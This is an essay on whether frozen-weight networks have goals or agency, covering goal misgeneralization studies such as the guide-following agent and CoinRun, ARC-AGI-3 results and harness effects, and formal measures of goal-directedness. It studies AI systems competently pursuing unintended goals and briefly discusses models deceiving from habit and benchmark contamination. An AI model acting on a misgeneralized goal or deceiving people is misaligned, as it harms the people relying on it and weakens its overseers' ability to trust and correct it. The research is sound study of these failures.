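*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside and have no agency in a meaningful sense, because their results come mainly from design decisions, including random factors and errors. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) likewise traces an algorithm's objectives to the people who built it. The argument seems especially strong for a network with frozen weights, because the designers chose an objective, training maximized it and then stopped, and the network can now only execute it.

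The last step is wrong. The objective in the sphere worlds was to score points, and an agent that follows the anti-expert loses points. It is executing a policy that scored well in the training worlds rather than pursuing points. The objective helps explain where the policy came from, but doesn't determine what the policy does when a guide starts to mislead.

Every frozen network only executes a policy that training produced, including the one that plays Sokoban by extending and comparing routes. A defender of the argument could still say this of the agent that follows a misleading guide, but whether executing a policy excludes having goals depends on what the policy does. The fixed objective alone is therefore no longer enough to establish the conclusion.

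The usual reply is that natural selection shaped animals in a similar way, and they are still agents. Selection favors reproduction, but as Langosco and colleagues point out, people tend to care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible.

I think the reply succeeds, but it proves less than people sometimes take from it.

This example shows that an outside origin doesn't rule out agency, but it leaves open whether a given network has any. Selection also produced the pigeon that kept pecking at a light after pecking began to cancel its food. A system can also depart from its designer's purpose without having a purpose of its own. A compass near a magnet points steadily in the wrong direction, but we wouldn't say it has the goal of finding magnets.

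The reply also doesn't address one argument for the tool view. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* bases agency on the ability of organisms to build and maintain themselves. By that criterion, a blackbird is an agent and the network isn't, however either behaves, so no experiment with spheres could change either classification.

### A wrong goal or no goal

*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind's short account of the sphere experiment, describes an agent that "competently pursues the goal" of following its partner. The full paper defines a system as having a goal in some setting if it performs a certain task well there, even if it doesn't represent the goal internally or desire it.

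In this sense the agent does have a wrong goal, and the label is useful. From it we can predict that the agent will get around obstacles to stay with the guide, and that its score will end up far below zero instead of near zero. We can also predict that more skill can do more harm, since an agent that followed the anti-expert faster would lose points faster. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes this point about planners, which may pursue a wrong goal more effectively once they have a better model of the world.

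Goal-directed control, in the psychologists' sense, asks for more. Following didn't weaken when it led to losses, so the agent fails that test as far as reward is concerned. It might still pass with the partner's company as the outcome, but then it should have no reason to repeat a wrong route once the partner has gone. The goal would have to be something like "go where the guide went". Even that may be too generous, because Bhoopchand and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agent remembers the order of the spheres or just a path over the ground. They suggest moving the spheres at the moment the guide leaves. (A later section applies formal measures of goal-directedness to these cases.)

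Perhaps the agent does pursue reward but treats the guide as infallible, which would make its prior the problem, not its goal. An episode in the 2022 version of the work counts against this. The bot led correctly for 900 steps and then began to go wrong. By then the agent had experienced a rewarding route, which it normally repeats when a guide disappears, but it kept following the bot and lost reward. The correct order never changed within a training episode, so a reward-seeker had as much reason to trust the order that had just earned reward as to trust the guide, and the losses were further evidence for the order. This is only one illustrated episode, but it would be easy to repeat it with the bot going wrong at different times.

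The CoinRun agent shows how hard it can be to name an agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues trained it with a critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides the learning of the part that acts. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, but when they made that wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The critic's estimates fit the goal of reaching the wall, while the agent's behavior fits the goal of going right, and neither is the goal of getting the coin.

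Some trained agents do show orderly preferences in new situations. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach particular objects in mazes, such as a red cross. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, for 276 different pairs. They could fit a single score to each object for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach first more often for 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting. Nothing in training required this consistency. It is evidence against the idea that behavior becomes disorderly outside training, but a simple attraction to certain shapes and colors could also produce it, without any weighing of outcomes. The sphere agent's behavior is also consistent, and the experiments give no sign that the agent compares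 the outcome of that behavior with any alternative.

### What variety in training changes

Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training the agent with many kinds of guide, including noisy ones and ones with different objectives, so that it learns whom to copy. *Peer Learning* (2023) gives this some support. Its agents learned in groups by advising one another, and they isolated malicious members while still benefiting from honest but weak ones. However, they encountered malicious advice during training, which the sphere agent never did.

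A little variation in training can help a lot if it is the right kind. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. Shah and colleagues varied its position only within the last fifth of the level, and their agent then went for coins anywhere. The levels had already differed in many other ways, but this didn't help because the coin was always at the end. The sphere worlds likewise varied in size, terrain, obstacles and the guide's speed, but not in whether the guide was right.

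Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and a share α of training levels tell the intended goal apart from a substitute. A policy that pursues the substitute everywhere does as well as possible on the other levels and loses at most one point on these, so its average shortfall is

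$$V^{*}-V_{\text{substitute}}\le(1-\alpha)\cdot 0+\alpha\cdot 1=\alpha$$

Training that stops within ε of the best possible average can therefore end with the wrong policy whenever α is no larger than ε.

An ideal learner with a one-in-a-million prior that its guide is bad would abandon a bad guide after about six losses. But if bad guides appeared in one training episode in a million, a network that always followed its guide would fall short of the ideal by at most a millionth of the scoring range on average. Ordinary training would barely correct such a small shortfall, so the network would probably behave as if its prior were zero.

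Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with simulated mice in three maze environments. The cheese was usually in a corner in the first and on a dish in the second. In the third, the mouse had to collect keys to open chests. With standard training, the mouse reliably pursued the right goal in the corner and key environments only once about 10% of levels distinguished it from the wrong one. In the dish environment, 1% was enough.

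They also tried choosing levels by regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the current policy's score. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese has moved, so the program trains it on more of those levels. In the corner environment, every version of this method worked when 1% of levels distinguished the goals. The most capable version, which used the actual best possible score for each level, worked in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Versions that had to estimate the best score were less reliable, and in the key environment one did worse than standard training. The method also needs a program that can generate levels that distinguish the goals and reward them correctly, because if the program generates only honest guides, there are no high-regret episodes to select.

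Letting the weights keep changing after training doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. A follow-up post by members of the DeepMind team, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, describes a simulated woodcutter that never stopped learning. It got better at chopping until it had felled every tree, and it learned to leave some standing only after a long period of almost no reward. If the trees couldn't have grown back, it could never have recovered.

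Later training may also leave an earlier goal partly in place. When Brown and Young trained agents on one object and then on another, the agents kept some attraction to features of the first, even features the second lacked. Agents trained on more features pursued more kinds of object. Retraining the sphere agent with dishonest guides might therefore make it more selective but leave some tendency to follow.

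## Language-model agents in unfamiliar games

The bandit networks, AdA and the sphere-following agent each trained on one family of tasks, so researchers could say fairly precisely what was off-distribution for them. That is harder for the leading language models of 2026, which train on a huge variety of text and problems. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games without instructions, is meant to solve this by using newly invented tasks that the models can't have trained on. The best models scored under 1% on it in March 2026, and one scored 100% that November.

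### What a player sees

The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, describes the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They rely on ideas that people acquire early in life, such as objects, symmetry, gravity and the notion that some things pursue goals.

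Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the game's basic rules, while later levels combine rules from earlier ones. Nobody explains the controls or what counts as winning. At launch, the models' prompt contained only a statement that they were playing a game and that their goal was to win, plus instructions for replying with an action.

The foundation calls one of the skills it tests "goal-setting" and links it to the player's own "intrinsic drive". This overstates what the games require, because the prompt supplies the aim of winning, much as AdA received its goal as an input. The player has to discover which arrangement of the grid ends the level. That is a hidden fact about the game, like the position of the rewarding spot in the robot example.

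Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation accepted only games that at least two of them finished on their first encounter. The claim that people can solve every game therefore does not mean that a typical person would. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a person typically finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a actions, the model's score for that level is

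$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets a quarter of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. Suppose a model takes as many actions as the person on each of the first three levels and twice as many on the fourth, then fails the fifth. It scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × ¼)/15, or 47%, for the game. A cap prevents very efficient play on some levels from making up for levels the model didn't finish. The total score is the average over all games.

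A model could therefore score 70% by finishing every level with about 19% more actions than the human baseline, or by playing most levels perfectly and failing the rest, so the score doesn't measure the share of games it solved.

Very low scores are easier to interpret. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so any level it completes earns at least 1/25, or 4%. A model with a total of 0.5% can have completed at most an eighth of the levels, counted by weight, so the models at launch failed most of the test rather than just completing it slowly.

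The formula counts only actions in the game, and a model can compute for any length of time between them. So the score measures how much experience the model needs, but not how much calculation it does with that experience.

### Keeping the games out of training

The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private. It uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and guards the other 55 closely for its annual competition. It deliberately made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics.

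The developers also tried to keep the games from resembling one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This is a low bar, because two games have to share almost everything to fail. If each game needs a program of 100 lines and the two have 80 lines in common, a program for both would take 120 lines, which is only 40% shorter than 200, so the games would pass.

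Even so, the private games are a harder test of novelty than AdA's test tasks, because those came from the same generator as its training tasks. But only the games themselves are secret. Their format has been public since a preview in summer 2025, so a developer could train a model on thousands of imitations.

The foundation thinks something like this happened with its two earlier tests, which used static puzzles made of colored grids. Such puzzles are stored as numbers, each standing for a fixed color. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the color code, yet the model's written reasoning used the correct colors. This shows that the model had trained on such puzzles, but not that it had stored the answers to new ones.

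### From under 1% to 100%

In the foundation's launch results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.50%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%. Later models did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores then rose quickly over the summer.

| Model | Result published in 2026 | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
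|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the 30.2% result, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both September figures. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's November scores for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and for Fable in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all now scored above 97%.

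The same list shows that skill at static puzzles doesn't guarantee skill at games. A DeepSeek model from October scored 78.1% on the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 but only 5.81% on the games in ARC-AGI-3.

GPT-6 Astra also needed less experience than people did. In the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people, even once the models could win.

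On December 4, ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition, whose winning programs are open source and run without an internet connection. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the research team Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. The same team had won the summer 2025 preview with 12.58%, using a small network that predicted which actions would change the game's image. Competition entries are weaker evidence of general adaptability because their makers build them for these games. Some may also retrain their weights during the test, as winners of earlier ARC contests did, in which case their improvement isn't in-context adaptation.

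### Where the adaptive system ends

GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from the same weights. They differ because of the harness, the software around a model that controls what it can remember and which tools it can use.

In July, OpenAI and ARC Prize were already disputing how a test harness should handle a model's reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI reran the model with its reasoning preserved and older material summarized, and reported a score above Opus 5's. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup makes comparisons fair. It now publishes results from both a standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and an adapted one, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

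Taking notes is harder in an unfamiliar game because the player has to decide what to write down before knowing what matters. A bandit player who knows the rules needs to record only four counts. In an unfamiliar game, a player may discover on turn 90 that solving the level depends on a block that didn't move on turn 12. A player who left the block out of the notes no longer has that evidence.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six reasoning settings. In the standard harness, its score rose from 17.5% at "low" to 62.7% at "max". In the adapted harness, every setting scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, including "none". Keeping the record intact, as the adapted harness does, helped far more than extra reasoning at each move.

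The 62.7% and 99.9% scores come from two different systems with the same weights. The system that adapts consists of the weights and whatever stores and returns the record of play. ARC Prize describes nothing in the adapted harness that contains information about the games, so it is reasonable to credit the higher score to the model's ability to adapt when it has a working memory.

Other harnesses contribute more. Researchers at Duke University built one around Claude Opus 4.6 while working with three public games. On a version of the game TR87, the model scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it, but on BP35 it scored 0% either way. The ARC-AGI-3 paper concludes that such software doesn't carry over to unseen games. But TR87 isn't among the three games the paper says the researchers targeted, so the harness may have carried over to one new game and not to another. Either way, the researchers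 did some of the adapting themselves when they worked out a strategy and put it into code. Extra machinery can also fail to help. ARC Prize (2026) notes that one mid-year prize-winning entry got its best score with all of its extra machinery turned off.

Researchers can also treat the software as part of the environment. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) does this, so it counts ARC-AGI-3 without images as a different environment even though the game is the same. Either choice works for comparing models if researchers state it. But to judge whether training prepared a model for a task, researchers have to include the setup in the task's description, because the model may have trained with its reasoning preserved and then been tested in a setup that deletes it.

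### Written reasoning at decision time

A language model runs one pass through its network for each token it writes, and that token becomes part of the input for the next pass. If it writes a thousand tokens of reasoning before it acts, it runs a thousand passes, and each can use the results of earlier ones. Fang and Rajan's three-layer transformer had only one pass to answer a query.

Write h for the record of the game so far, z for the reasoning and a for the action. The model's policy is then

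$$\pi_\theta(a\mid h)=\sum_{z}p_\theta(z\mid h)\,p_\theta(a\mid h,z)$$

The weights θ are frozen, so the left-hand side was fixed when training ended, and in this sense the model still has a compiled policy. But training didn't compute everything it fixed. To get an action from the model, someone has to run it and let it generate z, whose contents depend on a game that didn't exist during training. Similarly, a chess program's code fixes its moves, but the program still has to search for them.

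Some of this work is visible in the notes and code the model writes. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for each game. In one note, written before it made the moves, the model listed in order which mechanism to extend, which to retract and which to shorten. In a separate test, the model could also write and run programs. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Searching for a route through a newly discovered maze is decision-time planning. Researchers had to probe the Sokoban network's activity to find its plans, but this search is in readable code. Because the code runs outside the network, it shows that the combined system plans but doesn't show how the network alone would choose.

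A model may write notes in plain text without acting on them. With the standard harness, an experimenter could easily test this by swapping the coordinates of two controls in the notes and seeing whether the model clicks in the wrong place. ARC Prize's account of the replays doesn't include such an experiment.

Defenders of the amortized reading can reply that training also produced the habit of reasoning. The ARC-AGI-3 paper makes a version of this argument. It grants that reasoning let models adapt to new tasks, and that models without test-time reasoning still did poorly on the first ARC test in March 2026. But it holds that reasoning works well only where a model knows enough about the subject and where training could check answers automatically. On this view, models still depend on training for particular tasks, but they now learn ways of reasoning about those tasks instead of the answers.

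The paper describes how training could undermine a test of adaptation. A developer has a model generate new puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then trains it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the training puzzles could lie so close together that a new one requires little or no adaptation.

This reply is right about where the method came from, but that doesn't mean the model retrieves its solutions. A general method can produce answers that weren't in the training data, as the regression networks did once they had trained on enough tasks. The open question is how much a game can differ from familiar ones before the method stops working.

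### Familiar and unfamiliar mechanics

Claude Opus 5 provides some evidence on that question. ARC Prize credited the model's jump to 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to better logical reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain.

The article also reports results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and roughly tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

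A player who knows the rules before acting hasn't learned them by experiment. The opening picture must have been enough for the model to recognize the kind of game, as it is for people who see a maze. Participants in the 2020 forum argument called this locating a task. The drop on the unfamiliar combination is more informative, because a strong expectation about the rules helps when it is right but hinders when it is wrong, as with the networks trained on linked bandits. Ning considers the pattern consistent with training on games of this genre, but Witness can't show what Anthropic's training contained. The comparison also covers only a few games and uses a model that later ones have far surpassed.

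The scores since September make it less plausible that recognition alone explains the results. GPT-6.2 Astra finished private games whose mechanics mostly don't appear in the public set, using no more actions than humans. If it was only recognizing them, its training must have covered nearly everything the foundation's designers came up with. More likely it combines familiar parts and works out the rest during play, but outsiders can't measure how much it does of each without knowing the training data.

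### Work without a winning screen

A model that succeeds at these games may adapt less well to unfamiliar work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its staff's work and graded the results by hand. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

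The model behaves very differently in games than in design and programming tasks. To get through a level, it has to drop wrong ideas about the rules. Feedback may explain the difference. A game shows the result of each action immediately, and a level doesn't end until the player has won. A stock design or a half-built program may give no sign that more work is needed.

If so, the complaints are better evidence about when the model adapts than about its capacity to adapt. Researchers could check by giving the model an outside critic for design and coding tasks, or by removing the games' signal that a level is complete. The complaints may also reflect a lack of skill that feedback would not fix.

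*The Epoch Brief* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a benchmark that tests whether models learn from experience by having them play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly. By early July, Epoch had seen little evidence that they did. The record on ARC-AGI-3 was still below 8% at that time, so this finding may be as out of date as the scores from March.

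## How the cases compare under definitions of agency

A bandit network, AdA and GPT-6 Astra all adapt with frozen weights, but whether that makes them agents depends on the definition of agency. Some researchers define agency by how a system would respond if its actions had different effects, and others by how well a goal predicts its behavior. Others look at the training that produced the system or at what it computes before it acts. The same network can be an agent under one definition and not under another. The cases to compare are the bandit networks, Wang and colleagues' two-step network, AdA, Fang and Rajan's maze transformer, the regression transformers, the agent that follows a guide, and the language models that play ARC-AGI-3.

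### Adapting when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The paper motivates this definition with the example of a rock that happens to fit a pipe and blocks the water perfectly without trying to. The rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider, whereas a firm that sets prices to maximize profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

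Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares, which can go left or right. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse gets where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability

$$0.75\times 0.9+0.25\times 0.1=0.70$$

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times out of four. The two numbers trade places, and a mouse that learns of the change and starts choosing left is an agent. The swapped transitions in the two-step task pose the same problem.

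As a control in the formal test, the experimenter makes the mouse end up in the same place whatever it chooses, then moves the cheese. An agent now has no reason to change its choice, so if the choice still changes with the cheese, the cheese is merely triggering it. A similar step distinguishes goals from means. If the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, its position was only a means.

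Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to a thermostat. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, they consider the reinforcement learning training process an agent, but not, in general, the trained policy, because it is frozen.

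Networks with memory may be an exception. To explain how a mouse could become aware of a change, the researchers imagine putting it in the same grid again and again, so that it can adjust its rule from one episode to the next. A meta-trained network can do this with frozen weights. Write m for its memory at the start of an episode, o for an observation and a for an action. Then

$$\pi_m(a\mid o)=\pi(a\mid m,o)$$

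The function π on the right doesn't change after training. The rule π_m on the left, which maps observations to actions within one episode, changes with the memory. If "policy" means π, every frozen network fails the test and only its training process can pass, whereas a network can pass by itself if "policy" means π_m. The repeated grid fits the second reading better, and only that reading separates the seven cases.

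The bandit networks then pass, because they switch arms when the rewarding arm changes. The 8,855-entry table also passes, because the definition concerns what a system would do, regardless of mechanism. ARC-AGI-3 is close to a direct test, because players must discover what their actions do in each game. The regression transformers fail, because their predictions don't affect what they see next and they never receive scores for them.

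The two-step network adapts when a different end state is rewarded, but its training did not reward adapting when actions start to lead to different states. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies agents correctly if agents respond optimally to every change of this kind. Trained networks don't respond optimally to all of them, so the same network can behave as an agent toward some changes and as a mechanism toward others.

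The method can show whether the guide-following agent adapts to the guide or to reward, which training could not. It changes only one feature of the situation at a time. If the guide takes a different route, so does the agent. If the guide's route stays the same but a different order of spheres earns points, the agent keeps following and loses points. It therefore adapts to the guide, not to reward. To show that following is the agent's goal, an experimenter would still need the control, in which the agent's movements make no difference.

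*Discovering Agents* gives a yes-or-no answer, but *Agency from a causal perspective* treats some ingredients of agency as matters of degree. A thermostat can only choose the heater's output, while most people can choose among many actions. Influence varies too, since a language model that millions of people use affects more than one that only its developers use. By these measures, a bandit network has very little agency even if it adapts perfectly. Influence also depends on where people deploy a system, so two copies of the same network can differ in influence.

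Adapting to many changes may require knowledge of causes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives a procedure for working out the parameters of a causal model from an agent's choices. The experimenter mixes two interventions in different proportions and finds the mixture at which the best action changes. By analogy, an experimenter could offer a bandit player with one pull left a choice between an unfamiliar arm and one with a known payout rate, then raise the known rate until the player switches. The known rate at that point is the player's estimate for the unfamiliar arm.

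A policy that adapts well to enough changes must contain information about cause and effect. But the procedure for recovering that information uses only the policy's choices, so it would recover the same parameters from a lookup table that made the same choices. It therefore can't show that a system uses a causal model when it acts.

### Predicting a system from its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the intentional stance, in which we treat a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict its behavior. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*.

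An observer records a system's inputs x and outputs y, then compares two kinds of explanation. One is a collection of mechanisms, each a direct rule from inputs to outputs. The other is a collection of goals, each with the behavior to expect from a system that pursues it and sometimes makes mistakes. If the mechanisms together give the outputs a probability of M_d, the goals give them M_g, and the observer starts with even odds, then

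$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}$$

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing four colored balloons. Each balloon is a possible goal, and each possible mechanism chooses the next move from the previous move and the type of cell ahead. If the triangle is already heading right and makes ten moves along an open row to the red balloon, the formulas give those moves a probability of about 1/44 under the goals and 1/880 under the mechanisms. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then about 95%.

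A rule as simple as "keep going" would produce the same ten moves, but it does badly in this comparison because it is one of about 280 trillion fixed mechanisms, while there are only four goals. The result therefore depends heavily on which goals and mechanisms the observer considers.

Three examples show how the approach works outside the grid. A desire to reach the ground is a poor explanation of a falling stone's motion because it doesn't account for the parabolic path. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it's cold" is about as simple as "keep the room at this temperature". The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, plays well even without searching ahead. Describing the network as trying to win at go is much briefer than listing its weights, so the intentional stance is a useful way to understand it.

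AdA resembles the AlphaGo network in that its behavior has a short description in terms of a goal, "makes the stated goal true," but no known short mechanical description. The two-step network is closer to the thermostat, because the tally rule predicts the same choices as the goal of collecting reward and is about as simple.

Kenton and colleagues object that this approach relies only on what a system actually does, so it may count the accidentally useful rock as an agent. It also provides little evidence about agency when a system makes a single choice between two actions, because every possible policy is then easy to describe.

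MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett's idea but measure a degree. Their maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it has a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

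Here π is the system's policy and U is a utility function that expresses the goal. D is a decision, Pa_D is the information available to the system for that decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of available actions. For each level of success at the goal, the set Π_U contains the most random policy π′ that reaches that level. The formula uses whichever of these policies best predicts the system's decisions, so a system that achieves the goal poorly can still count as goal-directed.

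Suppose a mouse sees whether some cheese is to its left or right, then moves one way. If it always moves toward the cheese, the best model gives each of its choices a probability of 1, while random guessing gives 1/2. Its score is

$$\log 1-\log\tfrac12=\log 2\approx 0.69$$

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A mouse that moves toward the cheese 80% of the time scores

$$0.8\log 0.8+0.2\log 0.2-\log\tfrac12\approx -0.50+0.69=0.19$$

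and one that moves at random scores 0.

The formula doesn't depend on how a system reaches its choices. In the two-step task, a planner and a table that make the same choice after every history have the same policy, so they get the same score. If they made ten choices, each with one best action out of two, both would score 10 log 2, or about 6.9. The maximum score grows with the number of choices and actions, so we can't use raw scores to rank AdA against a bandit network.

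MEG also gives the highest score to a system that always takes the worst action for a goal, because such a system is as predictable as one that always takes the best. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a possible correction that makes the score negative when a system does worse than chance. The correction matters for the guide-following agent. In a simplified version of its world, the agent sees where its guide is heading and chooses among four spheres, one of which earns a point while the other three each lose one. Following the guide is then the best policy if the guide is honest and the worst if it is an anti-expert.

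With the correction, the agent scores log 4 (about 1.39) for the goal of earning points when its guide is honest, as in training, and −1.39 when its guide is an anti-expert. It scores 1.39 in both cases for the goal of following the guide. The description "it follows its guide" is therefore correct in both cases, while "it tries to earn points" is correct only in training.

### How the system learned

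A network that learned from reward and a network that learned to copy it perfectly would get the same MEG score. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that only the network that learned from reward is an agent.

Butlin discusses minimal agency, or what separates the simplest agents from everything else. On this account, an agent must produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, as a result of a process that includes learning. That process must also be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it uses information about how outputs affect later inputs and promotes some form of feedback over a whole episode.

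Butlin counts DQN as an agent but not AlexNet. AlexNet learned to label photographs from correctly labeled examples, and its label for one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. DQN learned to play Atari games from the score, so it could learn to make moves that earn no points immediately but let it score later.

Butlin disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about what happens to agency when training stops. Butlin prefers to judge agency by what caused a system's outputs rather than by whether the system can still learn. On this view, a frozen DQN remains an agent because its moves result from training that was sensitive to their consequences. Both accounts treat training as decisive, but Kenton and colleagues attribute the agency to the training process, while Butlin attributes it to the resulting network.

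By Butlin's standard, the maze transformer isn't an agent, even though it takes shortcuts to rewards. It learned to predict correct actions from finished records, and its predictions didn't affect its later inputs in training. Butlin says that even a perfect mimic of an agent is not an agent if it learned from correct answers. AdA partly imitated a teacher early on, but it also learned from reward, so it meets the standard.

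Butlin also says systems for solving bandit problems are generally not agents, because pulling an arm doesn't change the state of the environment. This seems wrong for at least some meta-trained networks. In Wang and colleagues' eleven-arm task, the network gives up reward on its first pull because the result reveals where the prize is. That pull changes what the network sees next, and training favored the pull for that reason, so the network seems to meet Butlin's conditions. Butlin's claim is more convincing for linked arms, where there is no reason to explore.

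Language models that have only learned to predict the next word aren't agents on this view either. The models that play ARC-AGI-3 have had further training, and if that training included reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, as seems likely, they would qualify as agents.

Butlin also differs from Shah and colleagues on what the guide-following agent's goal is. On Butlin's account, training on reward can give a whole system a goal, much as natural selection gave hearts the function of pumping blood by preserving those that did so. The agent's goal is then still to earn points, and it fails at this when it follows the anti-expert. Shah and colleagues instead infer the goal from the behavior and say that the agent competently pursues the wrong one. Butlin points out that having a goal through training differs from being goal-directed in the psychologists' sense, so even a habit can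 serve a goal.

A drawback of this approach is that two networks with identical weights could differ in whether they are agents, and no test of the networks themselves would reveal the difference. Butlin similarly accepts that a perfect replica of a living person, formed by chance in a swamp, wouldn't be an agent at first because it would have no history of learning.

### What the system computes before it acts

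In a later article, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement-learning systems can be minimal agents without planning, but that those that use a model of their environment to search forward can also act for reasons, a more demanding form of agency. Davoody Beni (2026) argues in *Agency as a functional kind* that a similar ability, making counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions, is the essential property of agency itself.

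A planner in the two-step task has this ability because it estimates the chance of reward for both actions, including the one it won't take. A player who uses the tally never makes this comparison. The maze transformer doesn't plan a path when it chooses, although it has already joined up parts of the route. A language model that writes a program to search a maze compares routes, if the program counts as part of the system. Nobody has looked for such comparisons inside AdA.

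*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that intent doesn't require planning. "System 1" is psychologists' term for fast, automatic thinking. A driver who brakes for a child clearly does so on purpose, without first comparing braking with the alternatives. The paper addresses harms such as deception, which people define in terms of intent. If intent required planning, a network that misled people from habit could not be deceiving them.

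*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) distinguishes "agency", a kind of process, from an "agent", a system whose internal architecture is capable of that process. Under these definitions, a network that can plan but answers from habit could be an agent that isn't currently exercising agency.

The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* makes the classic case for considering how a system works internally, although its subject is intelligence rather than agency. Block describes a machine that stores every possible one-hour conversation in which its side sounds like an ordinary person. At each turn, it finds a stored conversation that matches the one so far and produces the next line. It would sound intelligent, but it would only be looking up strings. Block concludes that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet differ in intelligence because they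 process information differently.

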